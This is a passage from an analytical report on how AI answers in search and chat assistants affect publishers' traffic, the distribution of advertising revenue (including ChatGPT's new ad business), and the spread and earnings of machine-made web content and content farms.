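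Search still brings the 50 biggest news sites nearly a third of their visits, and even the small publishers kept 40% of their search referrals. These figures don't fit the strongest version of the publishers' complaint. In *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links*, an article for Axios, the company's co-founder VandeHei (2026) writes that Google has "basically stopped sending people to websites" for answers and information.

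### Reviews, recipes, forums, reference and shops

Ziff Davis, the publisher of *PCMag*, depends heavily on people who look up a product before buying it. *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%* (Southern, 2026) reports that its unpaid referrals from Google fell again in late 2026, by about 37%. A year earlier, the company had said that 35% of its revenue depended on traffic and that half of this traffic came from search, according to Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings*. If search traffic therefore brings in 17.5% of its revenue, losing 37% of those visits would cost the company about 6.5% of its revenue. A site funded entirely by advertising that got half its visits from search would lose 18.5% of its revenue.

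People Inc., which owns *People* and the recipe site Allrecipes, lost 26% of visits to its core websites, but its digital advertising revenue fell by only 8% (Rijo, 2026, *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions*). A large company can sell advertising elsewhere or raise its prices, which a small recipe site that relies on automated auctions can't easily do.

Forums seemed to benefit at first, as in the study of Reddit comments described earlier. But Reddit's search referrals fell by over a million a week in October 2026, according to *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m* (Rijo, 2026). That is a small number for a site with 130.3 million daily users, but its user count had also stopped growing. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, has declined much further.

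For reference sites, the earlier comparison of Wikipedia's language editions is better evidence than raw traffic. Pew found that Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit were the most cited sites in AI summaries, together accounting for 15% of the links. They made up 17% of ordinary results, so the summaries had not made them much more prominent. Very few people clicked the links in summaries.

None of these records isolates online shops. The browser experiment found no clear loss of traffic from searches for something to buy. This is plausible because a driver who gets a tyre recommendation from an AI answer still has to order the tyre from a seller. That protection would weaken if people could complete the purchase inside the assistant.

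### Visitors from assistants

AI assistants send publishers very few readers. According to Tobitt, they brought an average of 0.4% of visits to the 50 biggest American news sites in July 2026, and only Reuters (1.7%) and The Hill (1.1%) got more than 1%. Chartbeat also found that chatbots account for less than 1% of referrals, even after page views from ChatGPT more than tripled in a year.

For the 50 news sites together, 0.4% is about 12 million visits a month, or one for every 50 they lost from search. If visits from assistants tripled every year, they would replace the lost search visits in three to four years. The real number may be higher, because a visit from a link opened in an app often arrives without a record of its source and is counted as "direct". Even if sites misclassified three visits from assistants for every one they identified, assistants would still bring less than 2%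 of the total.

The visits are also unevenly spread. Jarboe (2026), in *AI Search Isn't Replacing Google, It's Layering On Top*, reports from Similarweb data that 95% of clicks out of ChatGPT go to a handful of sites. Chartbeat found that sites with practical advice, such as on health or gardening, got more page views per article from chatbots than news sites did. That gives the car-repair site slightly better prospects than a newspaper, though both get very few visits from chatbots.

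### Rates that rise while visits fall

Publishers and Google both often quote click-through rates, which can change quite differently from the number of visits. *Google's AI Overviews are hurting clicks* (2025) cites a 56% drop in click-through at MailOnline, the website of DMG Media's *Daily Mail*. That drop applies only to searches with an overview. If 18% of searches had one, as in Pew's panel, and those searches had previously brought a proportionate share of the site's visits from Google, the site would lose about 10% of those visits.

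Click-through rates are also unstable. The marketing agency Seer Interactive tracked searches with AI overviews and found that click-through on ordinary results fell from 3.2% in January 2025 to 1.3% that December, then rose to 2.4% by February 2026. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Click Through Rates Improving For Organic Results With AI Overviews* (2026) notes that the July 2025 figure was 0.57% in earlier reporting but 1.8% in the new chart. A revision that large makes the data weak evidence of a recovery.

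Ziff Davis uses impressions to make the opposite case from Google's. *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic* (Rijo, 2026) reports that AI Overviews showed the company's links 2.7 billion times, ten times the number of clicks it received. But ordinary links also appear far more often than people click on them, so this ratio doesn't show how many visits the overviews took away.

### Google's account

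Google's fullest statement on traffic is *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025), published that August by the head of Google Search. Reid writes that total unpaid clicks to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier, and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning clicks after which the person doesn't quickly return to the results. She says reports of dramatic losses rely on flawed methods, isolated examples or changes that came before AI features. She also says people were moving towards forums, videos, podcasts and first-hand writing.

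Much of Reid's account is compatible with the publishers' records. Total clicks could hold steady while newspapers lose visits and video sites gain them, and the news figures include declines that AI can't explain. But Reid gives no numbers for clicks, so nobody outside Google can check whether the gains match the losses. She also lists in-depth reviews among the pages that benefit, which is hard to reconcile with what happened at Ziff Davis.

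She has since said that AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, in which someone opens a page, picks up a fact and leaves (Search Engine Land's *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*). The browser experiment found no sign that overviews had mainly removed visits of this kind. Even if they had, a site funded by advertising could still lose revenue. A driver who opens a page, reads the tyre pressure and leaves after ten seconds has loaded the advertisements, and the site may earn a cent from the visit.

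In June 2026 Google began telling some site owners how often their links appeared in its AI features, but Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) lists impressions and no clicks. The following month Nick Fox, a senior Google executive, said that the AI features sent websites billions of clicks a week, and repeated that Search as a whole sent billions a day. Search Engine Journal's *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* objects that neither figure can be checked. The figures are also too vague to show what share of Google's clicks come from AI features. If "billions" means anything from two to nine billion, the share could be anywhere from 3% to 64%.

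Google started adding clicks to the reports on 1 December 2026. It repeated the weekly figure and said that half of the sites whose links appear in its AI features every day have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*).

A site can belong to that half and still lose visits. Suppose 1,000 impressions used to bring it 50 clicks. After Google adds an overview, those 1,000 ordinary impressions bring only 30 clicks, and 100 more impressions inside the overview bring four. The click-through rate is 4% in the overview and about 3% overall, which counts in Google's favour even though the site has lost 16 of its 50 clicks.

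Early checks of the new reports were less favourable than Google's summary. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) describes a check of ten sites in which the combined click-through rate from AI features was less than half the rate from web search. In *Google has revealed its AI click data*, Wilson-Beales (2026), a consultant to publishers, found that the AI rate was usually lower on the sites he looked at. Impressions in AI features had risen on all of them, while click-through had fallen on most. He stresses that his sites aren't a fair sample of the web and that the reports can't show how much traffic AI has displaced. He also suspects that some of the "AI" clicks may be clicks on ordinary news headlines, because Google sometimes puts a box of headlines inside an overview.

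### The forecast of a 25% fall in searches

In February 2024 the research firm Gartner (2024) predicted that traditional search engine volume would drop by 25% by 2026, as people took their questions to chatbots. Publishers' losses can look like a confirmation, since search visits to the 50 biggest news sites fell by 42% in two years. But Gartner's forecast was about how many searches people make, and the visits a website gets also depend on how many searches lead to a click:

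visits from search = number of searches × visits per search.

The number of searches does not seem to have fallen. Reid wrote in 2025 that people were searching more than ever. *Google's AI Overviews are hurting clicks* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that July that overviews were driving over 10% more searches of the kinds that show them. Google has an interest in saying so, but the Similarweb data that Jarboe describes also suggest that people use AI search as well as Google, not instead of it. The earlier study of ChatGPT households also found no detectable overall drop in their use of search engines.

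Gartner could claim to be partly right if questions put to AI Mode don't count as traditional searches, since they add to Google's total while moving people away from its list of links. That would stretch the forecast, because Gartner expected search engines to lose out to chatbots, and Google would have kept the users.

The fall in visits per search has affected websites more than the change in the number of searches. If searches that show an overview became 10% more common and each brought 40% fewer visits, sites would receive 34% fewer visits from them (1.10 × 0.60 = 0.66). Google would handle more searches, but websites would be worse off than if searches had fallen as Gartner forecast and people had kept clicking at the same rate.

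## Where the advertising money is going

Advertising revenue has kept growing while visits to websites have fallen. Business Quarter's *Global advertising growth forecast rises to 11%* (2026) reports that WPP Media, which plans and buys advertising for large companies, expects worldwide revenue to rise by 11% in 2026, to about $1.3 trillion, excluding American political advertising. Madison & Wall, an advisory firm, also forecasts 11%, according to The Media Leader's *Social video to overtake TV amid ‘radical uncertainty’ in global ad market* (2026). Total revenue is not collapsing, so AI will have to change who gets the money if it is to bring down the advertising model, as Tim Berners-Lee feared.

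WPP Media published its forecast on 7 December, with little of the year left, so the growth rate should be close to the actual figure. Its earlier forecasts were well off, at 8.9% in *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) and 7.1% six months before that. WPP Media's figures imply a market of about $1.43 trillion in 2027, while the advertising group Dentsu expects $1.16 trillion, partly because the two companies measure different things.

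AI has also helped the advertising market by boosting the economy. WPP Media attributes some of the growth to heavy spending on AI infrastructure, according to *AI Search Ads Will More Than Double to $22.9 Billion Next Year* (Faisal, 2026). A slump in AI investment could therefore hurt advertising even if AI products themselves don't.

### Who gets the extra $130 billion

Sostav.ru's *WPP Media прогнозирует рост мирового рекламного рынка на 8,5% в 2027 году* (2026), a report in the Russian trade press, breaks the forecast down by channel. The last column of the table is calculated from the growth rates, and the "everything else" row is the total minus the four named channels.

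| Channel | Revenue in 2026 | Growth | Extra revenue compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | $453.9 billion | 21.5% | $80 billion |
| Search, including AI search | $279.5 billion | 10.8% | $27 billion |
| Online shops and other commerce | $201.3 billion | 11.9% | $21 billion |
| Television, including digital | $174.7 billion | 0.1% | under $1 billion |
| Everything else | about $206 billion | about 1% | about $1 billion |
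| Total | about $1,316 billion | 11% | about $130 billion |

Social media, search and commerce accounted for nearly all the growth. Revenue for everything else was roughly flat. The published figures are rounded, so the actual change could be anywhere from a 2% fall to a 3% rise.

The open web's advertising is mostly in that last group, which makes up 16% of the total. But the group also includes printed newspapers and magazines, radio, billboards and cinema, so the open web's share must be well below 16%. If all $206 billion in the group went to websites through automated auctions, and intermediaries kept the 27.2% that Fiducia measured, the sites would receive about 11 cents of each dollar spent on advertising worldwide. The real figure is probably much lower. However, retailers also use their customer data to place advertisements on other companies' sites, and WPP Media may count some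 of that spending as commerce.

British forecasts show the same split. The Advertising Association and the research firm WARC expected advertising spending in Britain to grow by 9.9% in 2026, with social media up 20.7% and retail media, the advertising that retailers sell, up 23%. They expected spending on national newspapers and magazines to fall. Business Quarter doesn't separate print from online spending, so the expected fall may have more to do with people giving up paper than with AI.

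### Google's pages and other people's

Google sells advertisements on its own pages and on other people's, and its parent company, Alphabet, reports the two separately. "Google Search & other" covers ads on search results and Google's other services, except YouTube, which has its own line. "Google Network" covers ads that Google places on other companies' websites and apps, including through AdSense and AdX. The annual accounts of Alphabet and of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, show how these businesses were changing before AI answers were common.

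| Advertising revenue | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search & other | $162.5 billion | $198.1 billion | +22% |
| YouTube | $29.2 billion | $36.1 billion | +24% |
| Google Network | $32.8 billion | $30.4 billion | −7% |
| Meta | $113.6 billion | $160.6 billion | +41% |

For every dollar Google took in from advertisements on other people's sites and apps, it earned about $5 from its own search pages and services in 2022 and about $6.50 in 2024. The gap is wider in what Google keeps, because it passes most of the money from those outside advertisements on to the sites and apps. If they all received the 68% that a small site typically gets through AdSense, their share of that money in 2024 was about $21 billion.

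The Network's decline began before AI Overviews launched. Of the $2.4 billion fall in annual Network revenue shown in the table, $1.5 billion had happened by the end of 2023. Advertisers were already moving to platforms with their own audiences.

The Network's revenue also gives a rough idea of the open web's share of advertising. WPP Media (2025) estimated global advertising revenue at $1.14 trillion for 2025, up 8.8%, which implies about $1.05 trillion for 2024. The Network's $30.4 billion was 2.9% of that. Many websites also sell space directly or through Google's competitors, so the open web's share could be larger, but some of the Network's revenue comes from phone apps, which aren't part of the open web.

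### A peak for ordinary search in 2028

WPP Media expects advertising in generative search, its term for AI answers and assistants, to bring in $9.8 billion in 2026, $22.9 billion in 2027 and more than $120 billion by 2030. The forecast includes ChatGPT, AI Overviews, AI Mode and Baidu's AI search products, according to 凤凰网's *AI搜索广告迎来爆发期，WPP预计明年市场规模将达229亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. China accounts for $5.1 billion of the 2026 total and the United States for $3 billion, but WPP Media expects the United States to take the lead in 2027.

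Traditional search advertising would keep growing until 2028, when it would reach $298.6 billion, and then fall to $249.9 billion by 2031. That would reverse a long run of growth, but leave traditional search only 7% below its 2026 level of about $270 billion. Including generative search, search advertising would be worth at least $370 billion in 2030, a third more than now.

The Media Leader reports that much of the growth in AI search advertising is coming from traditional search budgets. Google can keep that revenue as it moves from one part of its business to another. But if WPP Media's longer forecast is right, generative search will gain more than $110 billion between 2026 and 2030, while traditional search will be only $20 billion smaller in 2031 than in 2026. Most of the gain would therefore have to come from growth in the market or from other kinds of advertising, including ads on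 websites.

The figure for 2030 is much less certain than the one for 2026. It requires growth of about 74% in each of the three years after 2027, and WPP Media's forecast for a single year has just moved by four percentage points. The company also has an interest in the result. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) lists WPP and Dentsu among the agencies through which companies can buy advertisements in ChatGPT.

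### ChatGPT's first ten months of advertising

OpenAI began selling ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, at first to a small group of advertisers in the United States. In May it released a trial version of Ads Manager, a tool that lets any American business set up its own campaign. It also announced plans to extend the ads to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

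ChatGPT advertising was open in 63 countries by 24 September (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*). The following month it was open in 83, and OpenAI had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August (The Information, *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*).

On 31 August OpenAI announced that its ChatGPT advertising business had reached $1 billion in "annualized revenue run rate", meaning the revenue it would make in a year at its recent pace. In early December Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said that the rate had risen from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online sales day on 30 November (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)).

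Faisal reports that the $3 billion comes from a single day's spending. If so, OpenAI sold about $8.2 million of advertising on Cyber Monday, which comes to $3 billion when multiplied by 365. But shops advertise heavily that day because so many people are buying, so it is a poor guide to spending on an ordinary day. The $2 billion rate is a better guide to the business, though it isn't the total for an actual year either.

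OpenAI's actual advertising revenue for 2026 is likely to be far lower. It would be slightly less than $1 billion even if the annualized rate rose steadily from zero in mid-February to $1 billion at the end of August and $2 billion in mid-November, then was $3 billion for the rest of the year. That is less than 0.1% of the world's advertising spending, and about 3% of the $35 billion in total revenue that OpenAI has projected for the year.

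The number of advertisers grew faster than their total spending. At the end of August, spending at an annual rate of $1 billion across 20,000 advertisers averaged $50,000 each. By the autumn, $2 billion across 100,000 advertisers averaged $20,000 each. These averages are rough because the dates don't match exactly, but they fit OpenAI's statement that small and medium-sized businesses had become a substantial part of its customer base. The lower average could also mean that many new advertisers were only experimenting.

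John Battelle, who wrote a history of Google's rise, was amused by the announcement. In *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* (2026), he calls it "thirsty" and concludes that OpenAI hopes to repeat Google's story in different circumstances. One difference is that OpenAI already had more than a billion weekly users when it announced the $1 billion rate, so it was earning about a dollar a year from each. It has a lot of room to earn more by showing more advertisements or charging more for them.

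### How an advertisement reaches a conversation

OpenAI has outlined its ad system, but outsiders can't inspect it. The steps below combine information from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) and Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026).

1. A business sets up a campaign. It can choose which places and devices to target, upload a list of its products, and pay either for each click or according to results such as sales.
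2. Someone using ChatGPT asks for help. A language model built for the advertising system works out what the person wants, using several turns of the conversation and not just the latest message.
3. The system looks for relevant advertisements. Where the country and the person's settings allow it, the system can also draw on the person's wider use of ChatGPT.
4. Advertisers compete for the space in an auction.
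5. ChatGPT shows the winning advertisement with a label, separately from its answer.
6. If the advertiser has installed OpenAI's measurement code, its website or computers report back what the person did next, such as buying something. OpenAI uses these reports to measure and improve campaigns.

Suppose a driver tells ChatGPT that the steering wheel shakes at motorway speed, and later mentions a long drive on Friday. A search engine given only "steering wheel shakes" might show a general advertisement for tyres. A system that uses the whole conversation could show an advertisement for a garage with an appointment available on Thursday, which would be worth more to the garage, and probably to the driver, than a general one.

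OpenAI says that advertising does not influence the answers and that advertisers don't see people's private conversations. The ads still depend on what people say in the conversation. Search advertising has always worked this way, but people tell an assistant much more than they type into a search box.

Outsiders can't confirm from the company's description alone that advertising doesn't affect the answers. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions from accounts with and without advertising, and comparing how often the answers recommend advertisers' products. Any difference would need explaining. Finding none would be reassuring about the products tested, but it wouldn't rule out subtler effects, such as the assistant steering people towards conversations where advertising sells well.

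Battelle argues in *Advertising Built Generative AI. Now Comes the Remodel* that a company that commits to advertising also takes on the incentives that shaped social media feeds. OpenAI has reason to want more advertising revenue. Its total annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026)). In August the company said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. It didn't explain what that would involve, but the persuasive chatbots in the book experiment showed how well selling within a conversation can work.

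### Advertisers who saw no results

MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that several days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion rate, people at advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that they saw no results from ChatGPT advertisements. In its announcement, OpenAI cited an online shop that made three times what it spent on advertising over 28 days, and a technology partner for which more than 80% of visitors from these advertisements were new customers.

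Neither side has given representative evidence. People with a disappointing campaign have more reason to post about it, and OpenAI picked its own examples. The shop could also still lose money with a threefold return. If it keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for its goods, a dollar of advertising brings in $3 of sales but only 90 cents to cover the advertising. Some of those customers would probably have bought anyway, so an advertiser needs to compare people randomly chosen to see the advertisement with similar people who don't see it.

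Faisal cites a WPP Media finding that people are 4.4 times more likely to make a purchase when an AI agent helps them. This finding has the same weakness. Someone who asks an agent to find four tyres by Saturday has usually already decided to buy tyres, and the agent may have had nothing to do with that decision.

OpenAI has responded to advertisers' doubts partly by changing what they pay for. *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* introduced payment by the click and better tools for measuring results, and most campaigns now either pay by the click or use bidding aimed at a result such as a sale. If a click costs $2 and one in 200 people clicks, showing an advertisement 1,000 times costs the advertiser $10. If nobody clicks, it costs nothing, so OpenAI bears more of the risk that people ignore the advertisement. An advertiser can still pay for clicks that lead to no sales, but it can find that out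 and stop. The growth since August suggests that enough advertisers are satisfied, or at least still curious, to keep the business expanding.

### Advertisements in Google's AI answers

Google had a head start because it could put its existing customers' ads into its AI products. It began showing them in AI Overviews on American phones in October 2024, extended them to desktop in May 2025 and started testing them in AI Mode. According to Faisal, Google confirmed in early December 2026 that Search ads appear in both products.

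According to Google's guidance for advertisers, Google chooses an advertisement for an AI Overview based on the text of the overview as well as the question. If someone asks why a steering wheel shakes and the overview suggests that the wheels need balancing, an advertisement for a garage becomes relevant, even though the person didn't mention wanting a mechanic. AI answers can therefore make room for advertisements on searches that used to attract few bids, including many of the informational searches that bring readers to the car-repair site.

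WPP Media estimates that generative search outside China will bring in about $4.7 billion in advertising revenue in 2026. If ChatGPT accounts for nearly $1 billion of that, less than $4 billion is left for Google's AI answers and everyone else's, compared with about $270 billion for traditional search. Yet Google showed AI overviews on 42% of searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. The likely explanation is that an advertisement above or below an overview counts as ordinary search advertising, even though the overview may be what keeps the reader from going elsewhere. Google must earn far more from pages with AI answers than from advertisements inside those answers.

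### Why the money can grow while the sites lose it

Agarwal and Sen's experiment allows a rough calculation of how this happens. For every 1,000 searches that produced an overview, hiding it raised website visits from about 370 to 620 and left ad clicks at about 20. Suppose each website visit earns the site a cent, each ad click earns Google $2, and competition among advertisers raises the price of a click by 10% once some of them stop buying space on websites.

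| For 1,000 searches | Without an overview | With an overview |
|---|---|---|
| Websites' advertising income | $6.20 | $3.70 |
| Google's advertising income | $40.00 | $44.00 |
| Total | $46.20 | $47.70 |

In this example, total advertising spending grows by 3% while the websites' income falls by 40%. The prices are invented and the count of advertisement clicks is imprecise, but the result doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Google's income from these searches was several times the websites', so a small percentage rise in Google's income outweighs a large percentage fall in theirs.

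A tyre company will pay to advertise on good pages about wheels only if ads there sell tyres better than ads beside Google's AI answer. A mechanic whose advice the answer uses loses income, even though that advice still helps Google sell advertising.

AI accounts for only part of the websites' difficulty, because most of the year's new advertising money went to social media and shopping sites. ChatGPT has taken very little so far. Even if its advertising business earned $3 billion a year, all of it from the "everything else" group in WPP Media's forecast, that group would lose about 1.5% of its revenue. Generative search would take much more if it reached the $120 billion that WPP Media expects by 2030, which is more than half of the group's current revenue.

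## Measurements of machine-made content and what it earns

To show that the web is settling at low quality, researchers would need evidence that it contains a lot of machine-made content, that people read or watch this content, and that it is worse than what it replaced. They know much more about how much of it exists than about who sees it or how good it is.

### Counting pages

The best counts of machine-written pages use Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies a large part of the web. Researchers run a sample of its pages through a detector, software that estimates from the wording whether a language model wrote each one.

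*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used the largest sample and counted any page with text that a model had written or edited. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* looked for significant signs of AI writing on English pages. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covered only articles. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counted whole websites whose prose is mostly machine-made.

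| Study | Sample | Machine-made share | Detector errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, 2019–2026 | 24% of pages in August 2026 | Estimate corrects for false alarms and misses |
| Pew Research Center | 10,000 English pages from July 2026 | 10% of pages | No correction; about 1% of pages flagged in 2021, before ChatGPT |
| Graphite | 55,400 English articles, 2020–2026 | About 50% of new articles since early 2025 | Three detectors, with 1.4–1.8% false alarms and 0.1–2% misses |
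| He and Govindan | 117,069 English sites, 2020–2026 | 20.9% of sites first archived in early 2026 | 0.12% false alarms and 1.5% misses, but far more misses with the newest models |

Some of the differences arise because old pages stay online. In Pew's sample, more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI writing, compared with 10% of all pages.

Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for English pages alone, more than three times Pew's figure, although both studies used a free detector called Open Pangram. Correcting Pew's figure for the detector's errors would raise it only to about 13%. So most of the gap probably comes from where each study drew the line between human and AI writing, and from Visokay and colleagues leaving out very short pages.

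The studies also seem to disagree about the trend. Graphite found that the machine-made share of new articles had levelled off, while Visokay and colleagues found that the machine-made share of all pages was rising faster, by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025 compared with 4.6 in the two years before. If a constant half of new pages were machine-made, the share of all pages would move towards half ever more slowly. So the faster rise may come from pages that aren't articles, such as those where small businesses describe their services, or from owners using AI to rewrite old pages.

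### How often detectors are wrong

Even a 1% false-alarm rate matters when machine-made content is rare. He and Govindan point out that if 5% of sites are machine-made, a detector with that rate will be wrong about roughly one in six of the sites it flags. They reduce the problem by judging 15 pages from each site together. Visokay and colleagues ran their detectors on pages from before 2022, when very few could have been machine-made, to estimate how many false alarms to subtract. One detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5% of the pages in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language.

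Missing AI-written text is now a bigger problem for detectors than wrongly flagging human writing. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors on 495 passages by people and 594 by leading AI models. Two detectors never flagged a human passage, and the third flagged 4%. All three caught nearly everything the models wrote from a simple prompt, but they missed 10–18% of the passages in which a model imitated a particular author.

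Free detectors do much worse with recent models. In September 2026 He and Govindan generated 67 sites with the latest AI tool from Wix, a website-building company, and their method recognised none of them. A commercial detector from Pangram Labs identified all 67, but using it on 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for their method. He and Govindan's estimate of the AI-generated share of new sites fell from 25.0% in early 2025 to 20.9% in early 2026, but this may only mean that the models' output had become harder to detect. Visokay and colleagues also used free detectors, and they measured how often these missed AI-generated text by testing them on the output of older models, so the true share is probably above 24%.

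### What people find when they search

Machine-made text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked 90% of domains, compared with 11.6% in the top group of about 900 domains, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. They also cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers, published in summer 2025, which found AI use in roughly 9%, mostly at small local papers.

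For Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, the agency collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 searches in June 2025. Its detector classed 14% of the articles as machine-made, but only 7% of those in first place. Graphite had measured that detector's false-alarm rate at 4.2% and its miss rate at 0.6%, which allows a correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate).

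This gives about 10% of all the articles and 3% of those in first place.

Both figures are far below the 50% of new articles that Graphite found to be machine-made, but Google's filtering may explain only part of the difference. Search results include many articles from before ChatGPT, nearly all written by people. Older articles have also had more time to collect the links that help a page rank well. A fairer test would compare human and machine-made articles of the same age.

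Bing seems to have filtered much less. In 2025, He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on it. For 43.8% of them, the first ten results included at least one site made mostly by machine. Across all the results, such sites had a median position of 12th, compared with 11th for the others.

AI answers draw on machine-made pages too. Graphite's detector flagged 18% of the articles cited by ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. Allaham and Diakopoulos, in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), found that 27.8% of the sources cited by Microsoft's Copilot were machine-made. Across the AI search engines they studied, two thirds of the sites with machine-made sources had only one, so blocking the worst few sites would not remove most of these sources.

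*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) rated the sites cited in Google's AI Overviews as more credible than the first page of ordinary results shown beside them. But the cited pages did not support 11.0% of the 98,020 claims checked, and citing more credible sites did little to prevent this. An overview can therefore mislead a reader even if every page it cites is reliable.

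All these studies count search results or citations, not readers. Graphite suspects that machine-made articles get less traffic than human ones but has not measured it.

### What people see in feeds

Machine-made videos reach more people than one might expect from the web figures, because a feed can show people videos they never searched for. The video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and recorded the first 500 videos in Shorts, the site's feed of short videos. It classed 104 of them, or 21%, as AI-generated, according to The Decoder. Kapwing's staff sorted the videos by hand, according to Net Influencer, and the reports give no error rate. The feed of someone who has used YouTube for years could look very different from a new account's.

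*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined the top 30 results for searches on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland. Researchers coded the posts by hand and found AI images or video in about 25% of the TikTok results and 4.9% of the Instagram results. They were unsure about another 3.65% on TikTok and 0.7% on Instagram. More than 80% of the AI imagery looked like real photographs or film, so the researchers may have missed some AI posts. The gap between the apps suggests that a platform's choices affect how much machine-made material people see, although users also post different things on each.

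### What the producers earn

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counts AI content farms. It includes a site if AI produces a substantial part of the content, the site does not clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume that people wrote it. Pangram's detector finds candidates and NewsGuard's analysts check them. NewsGuard (2026) had identified 3,006 such sites by March, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and was finding 300 to 500 new ones a month.

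If the total had only just doubled over that year, NewsGuard would have added about 125 sites a month. The higher recent rate may mean that content farms are spreading faster, but NewsGuard had also just automated its search. NewsGuard sells the list to advertisers, so it benefits from alarm about the problem. Still, the true number is probably well above 3,006, because the count covers only news and information sites that an analyst has confirmed.

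One of these sites, News 24, invented a story that Coca-Cola had threatened to withdraw its sponsorship of the Super Bowl. Coca-Cola was not a sponsor. The page carried advertisements for Expedia, AT&T and other large companies. NewsGuard had earlier found 141 well-known brands advertising on AI content farms within two months. NewsGuard explains on its tracker that brands support such sites unintentionally, because automated auctions can place their advertisements on any site they haven't excluded.

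He and Govindan found that machine-made sites were built to earn advertising income. Among the sites they could examine, 16.9% of the machine-made ones used Google's AdSense, compared with 12.1% of the others. Only 3.1% of the machine-made sites asked for subscriptions or donations, compared with 8.6% of the others. The largest group with a single owner consisted of 18 sites, on subjects such as eggs, that had published more than 290,000 posts in total. Each site credited all of its posts to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait.

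Nobody outside the business knows what those 18 sites earn, but the break-even formula from the first section gives a rough idea of what they need to earn. At 10 cents a post, the text would have cost about $29,000. If the sites earned $10 per thousand visits, the owner would recover that cost after 2.9 million visits, or ten per post.

Advertisers who check where their money goes lose little to such sites. In the ANA's accounts for late 2025, fraud and sites that exist only to carry advertising together took about one cent of each dollar. Other advertisers may lose more. Even one percent of the $30.4 billion that advertisers spent through Google's network in 2024 is about $300 million, enough to pay for three billion pages at 10 cents each.

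Video producers can earn more per person. Kapwing looked at 15,000 of the world's most popular YouTube channels, the top 100 in each country, and found that 278 showed only low-quality AI videos. *More than 20% of videos shown to new YouTube users* reports that these channels had 63 billion views and earned an estimated $117 million a year. That averages about $420,000 per channel, but the ten biggest took $33.6 million between them.

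The $117 million equals about 0.3% of YouTube's 2024 advertising revenue, so losing it would barely affect the company, but it is a lot of money for the producers. Most of them live in middle-income countries such as India, Kenya and Ukraine, where YouTube can pay more than a typical wage, according to the journalist Max Read, cited by The Decoder. Kapwing's figure is an estimate, and YouTube may not have paid all these channels.

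### Visits by software

A content farm can also make money without any readers. Its owner runs software that opens the pages and loads the advertisements, and advertisers pay as if people had seen them. A million such visits at a cent each would bring in $10,000. Cheap pages help with this fraud by giving the software plausible sites to open.

In June 2026 Cloudflare reported that automated traffic had overtaken human traffic, partly because of a surge in AI agents, according to a post on a Japanese media blog, *「35％がAI製」ネット新規ページで米調査 「AIだらけ」リンクトインは100万人が「スロップ」通報* (kaztaira, 2026). Many crawlers and agents never load an advertisement, so the amount of automated traffic does not measure fraud.

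Fiducia's estimate that 0.1% of spending goes to invalid traffic is closer to a measure of fraud, but it misses software that imitates a person well enough to pass advertisers' checks. The true share of spending lost to fraud is therefore above 0.1%, and better imitation would raise it without changing the reported figure.

### What platforms have tried

Since March 2024, Google's spam rules have banned mass-produced pages made mainly to win search rankings, whether a person or a model writes them. Graphite suggests, but did not test, that the machine-made share of new articles levelled off because publishers learned that such articles rank badly. If that explanation is right, it would be good evidence that ranking can discourage the production of these articles as well as hide them. Graphite's earlier study found that only 12% of the articles in Google's results in 2024 were machine-made,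 so later rule changes can't explain that low share.

YouTube and Facebook have restricted payment instead. In July 2025 YouTube clarified that mass-produced and repetitive videos don't qualify for a share of advertising revenue, and Facebook said it would cut the reach and pay of accounts that keep reposting other people's work. Neither company banned payment for AI content as such. A producer who makes a slightly different monkey cartoon every day can argue that each one is original.

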